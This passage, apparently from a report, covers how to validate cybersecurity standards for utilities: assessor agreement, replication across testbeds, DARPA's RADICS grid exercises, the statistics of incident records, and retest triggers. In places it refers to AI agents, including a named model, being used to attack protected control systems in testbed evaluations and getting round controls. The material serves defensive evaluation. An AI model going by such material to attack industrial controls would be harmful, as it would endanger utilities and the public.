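A testbed tests controls that skilled engineers have installed correctly. At a real utility, an assessor has to decide whether the company has met each clause of the standard, and assessors may disagree when a clause is vague.

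A committee can check this by sending two independent assessors to the same 50 utilities. Suppose they judge whether each one's training data is "adequately protected". Both pass 30 utilities and both fail 5. They disagree about the other 15, of which the first assessor passes 8 and the second passes 7. They agree 70% of the time, which sounds respectable. But two assessors who passed utilities at random, at the same overall rates, would agree 62.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

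$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.70-0.625}{1-0.625}=0.2$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so a clause with a kappa near 0 needs rewriting. A clause such as "The database must reject any training record without a valid signature" would be much easier to judge, because the assessor can submit an unsigned record and see whether the database rejects it.

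Poor agreement also weakens the result from the testbed. If a fifth of the utilities that pass don't really have the controls, attackers' average success rate against all the utilities that pass is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 60% = 32%. The 35-point reduction then shrinks to 28 points, even if attackers don't adapt.

### Would the effect recur elsewhere?

A second laboratory should repeat the comparison on a different kind of plant. NIST measured side effects on both the chemical process and a system that makes separate items.

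Suppose attackers at a second testbed succeed in 20 of 40 attacks without the controls and 12 of 40 with them. The reduction is 20 percentage points, with an interval of −1 to 41. The gap between this result and the first study's is well within what chance would produce, so it would be misleading to report that only the first study found a benefit. If the controls work about equally well at both sites, combining the results gives a reduction of about 28 points, with an interval of 13 to 42. If there are good reasons to expect a difference, such as one plant having no operator on duty at night, the laboratories should report the two results separately.

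### Field exercises

Even two testbeds may share assumptions that fail outside the lab. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran into this problem with RADICS, a programme to develop tools for restoring the electricity grid during a cyberattack. The engineers wanted to carry out a "black start", in which a utility restores power without help from the wider grid.

DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes seven exercises between 2017 and October 2020. Most of the work took place on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York, where engineers had built miniature substations joined by power lines. Participants had to restore the substations one by one and deliver power to a critical building while a team of attackers interfered. E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* reports that the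 lines carried 13,200 volts and that the programme's manager, Walter Weiss, deliberately pushed the tools to their limits.

The field work exposed weaknesses that matter for validation. Tim Yardley, who led the testbed work, said some tools relied on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a real emergency, according to the University of Illinois' *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*. One sensor used machine learning to recognise unusual software on a grid controller from its radio emissions. At its first exercise, the sensor was not rugged enough for the conditions, and its alerts were too unreliable to use in real time. By the last exercise, its developers had fixed enough of these problems for it to warn the other teams of possible attacks.

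Twelve private-sector organisations sent staff over two years. In the final five-day exercise, volunteers from utilities and the National Guard ran the tools instead of the researchers. This is a good test of whether ordinary operators can use a control, which a laboratory test run by the control's inventors can't show.

DARPA's exercises are weaker evidence of how much the tools helped. DARPA presents the final exercise as proof that the tools can catch threats on the grid, but doesn't give restoration times with and without them. The exercises also changed during the programme, and they tested tools, not a standard. To validate a standard, two crews could restore similar lines, one with the required controls and one without, and then swap. Seven such exercises would still be too few for a precise estimate, but they could reveal a control that crews switch off because it gets in their way.

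### What incident records can show

Waiting to see whether utilities that follow the standard have fewer disasters could leave much uncertainty about the risk even after several years. Suppose 100 utilities follow it for three years and none has an AI-related outage. With 300 utility-years and no events, the 95% bound used earlier for failed attacks still allows a true rate of about 1% per utility per year ($1-0.05^{1/300}$).

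In the earlier illustration, the rate without any standard was only 0.1% a year. At that rate, there is a 74% chance of seeing no event in 300 utility-years, so one would expect a clean record whether or not the standard works.

Showing an improvement takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in annual risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, a study would need about 47,000 utility-years with the standard and as many without it. With 100 utilities in each group, the study would take about 470 years.

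If all 100 utilities share one model and would fail together, three years without a failure are closer to three observations than 300, and the same calculation puts the upper limit on the yearly failure rate at 63%. The comparison may also be biased, because better-run utilities are probably the first to adopt a voluntary standard.

Frequent events are easier to study than rare ones. If intruders reach the control network at 10% of utilities a year, and a standard halves that, about 470 utility-years in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. A regulator that has to phase in a requirement anyway could draw lots to decide which utilities start first, which would remove selection bias. Investigators would have to look equally hard for intrusions in both groups, because utilities with poor monitoring miss intrusions and so appear safer than they are.

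### When to retest or withdraw a standard

A validation result applies to the attackers and systems in the study, and both change quickly, as Claude Mythos Preview's progress at Cooling Tower showed. A standard that relies on stopping AI agents should therefore set a deadline for repeating the test, perhaps six months after the last one. Some events should trigger an earlier retest, such as the arrival of a markedly stronger model, a published way around one of the controls, or a change in how suppliers retrain their detectors.

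Repeating the whole study each time would be expensive, so the committee could begin with a quick check of 20 attacks on the protected copy, using the strongest agent available. Nine or more attacks would succeed in only about 4% of such checks if the success rate is still 25%, but in about 75% of them if it has risen to 50%. Nine successes would therefore be a reasonable trigger for a full study. Fewer would not prove that the rate has stayed the same, so the fixed date is still necessary.

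A committee shouldn't withdraw a requirement just because the interval includes zero. The result of −7 to 37 points is compatible with a large benefit, so it makes sense to run more attacks. If 400 attacks on each copy instead gave success rates of 60% and 58%, the reduction would be 2 points, with an interval of about −5 to 9. If the committee had decided beforehand that anything under 10 points wasn't worth the cost, it should then withdraw the requirement or replace the controls. It should act much sooner if a control is causing accidents.

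A control that fails against the newest agents may still be worth keeping against other attackers. If four out of five real attackers don't adapt, the controls in the first illustration would reduce attackers' average success rate to 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45% = 29%, less than half the original 60%. The committee could keep the firewall, the signatures and the operator's confirmation, but stop describing them as sufficient and add a limit in the PLC that no agent can change over the network.
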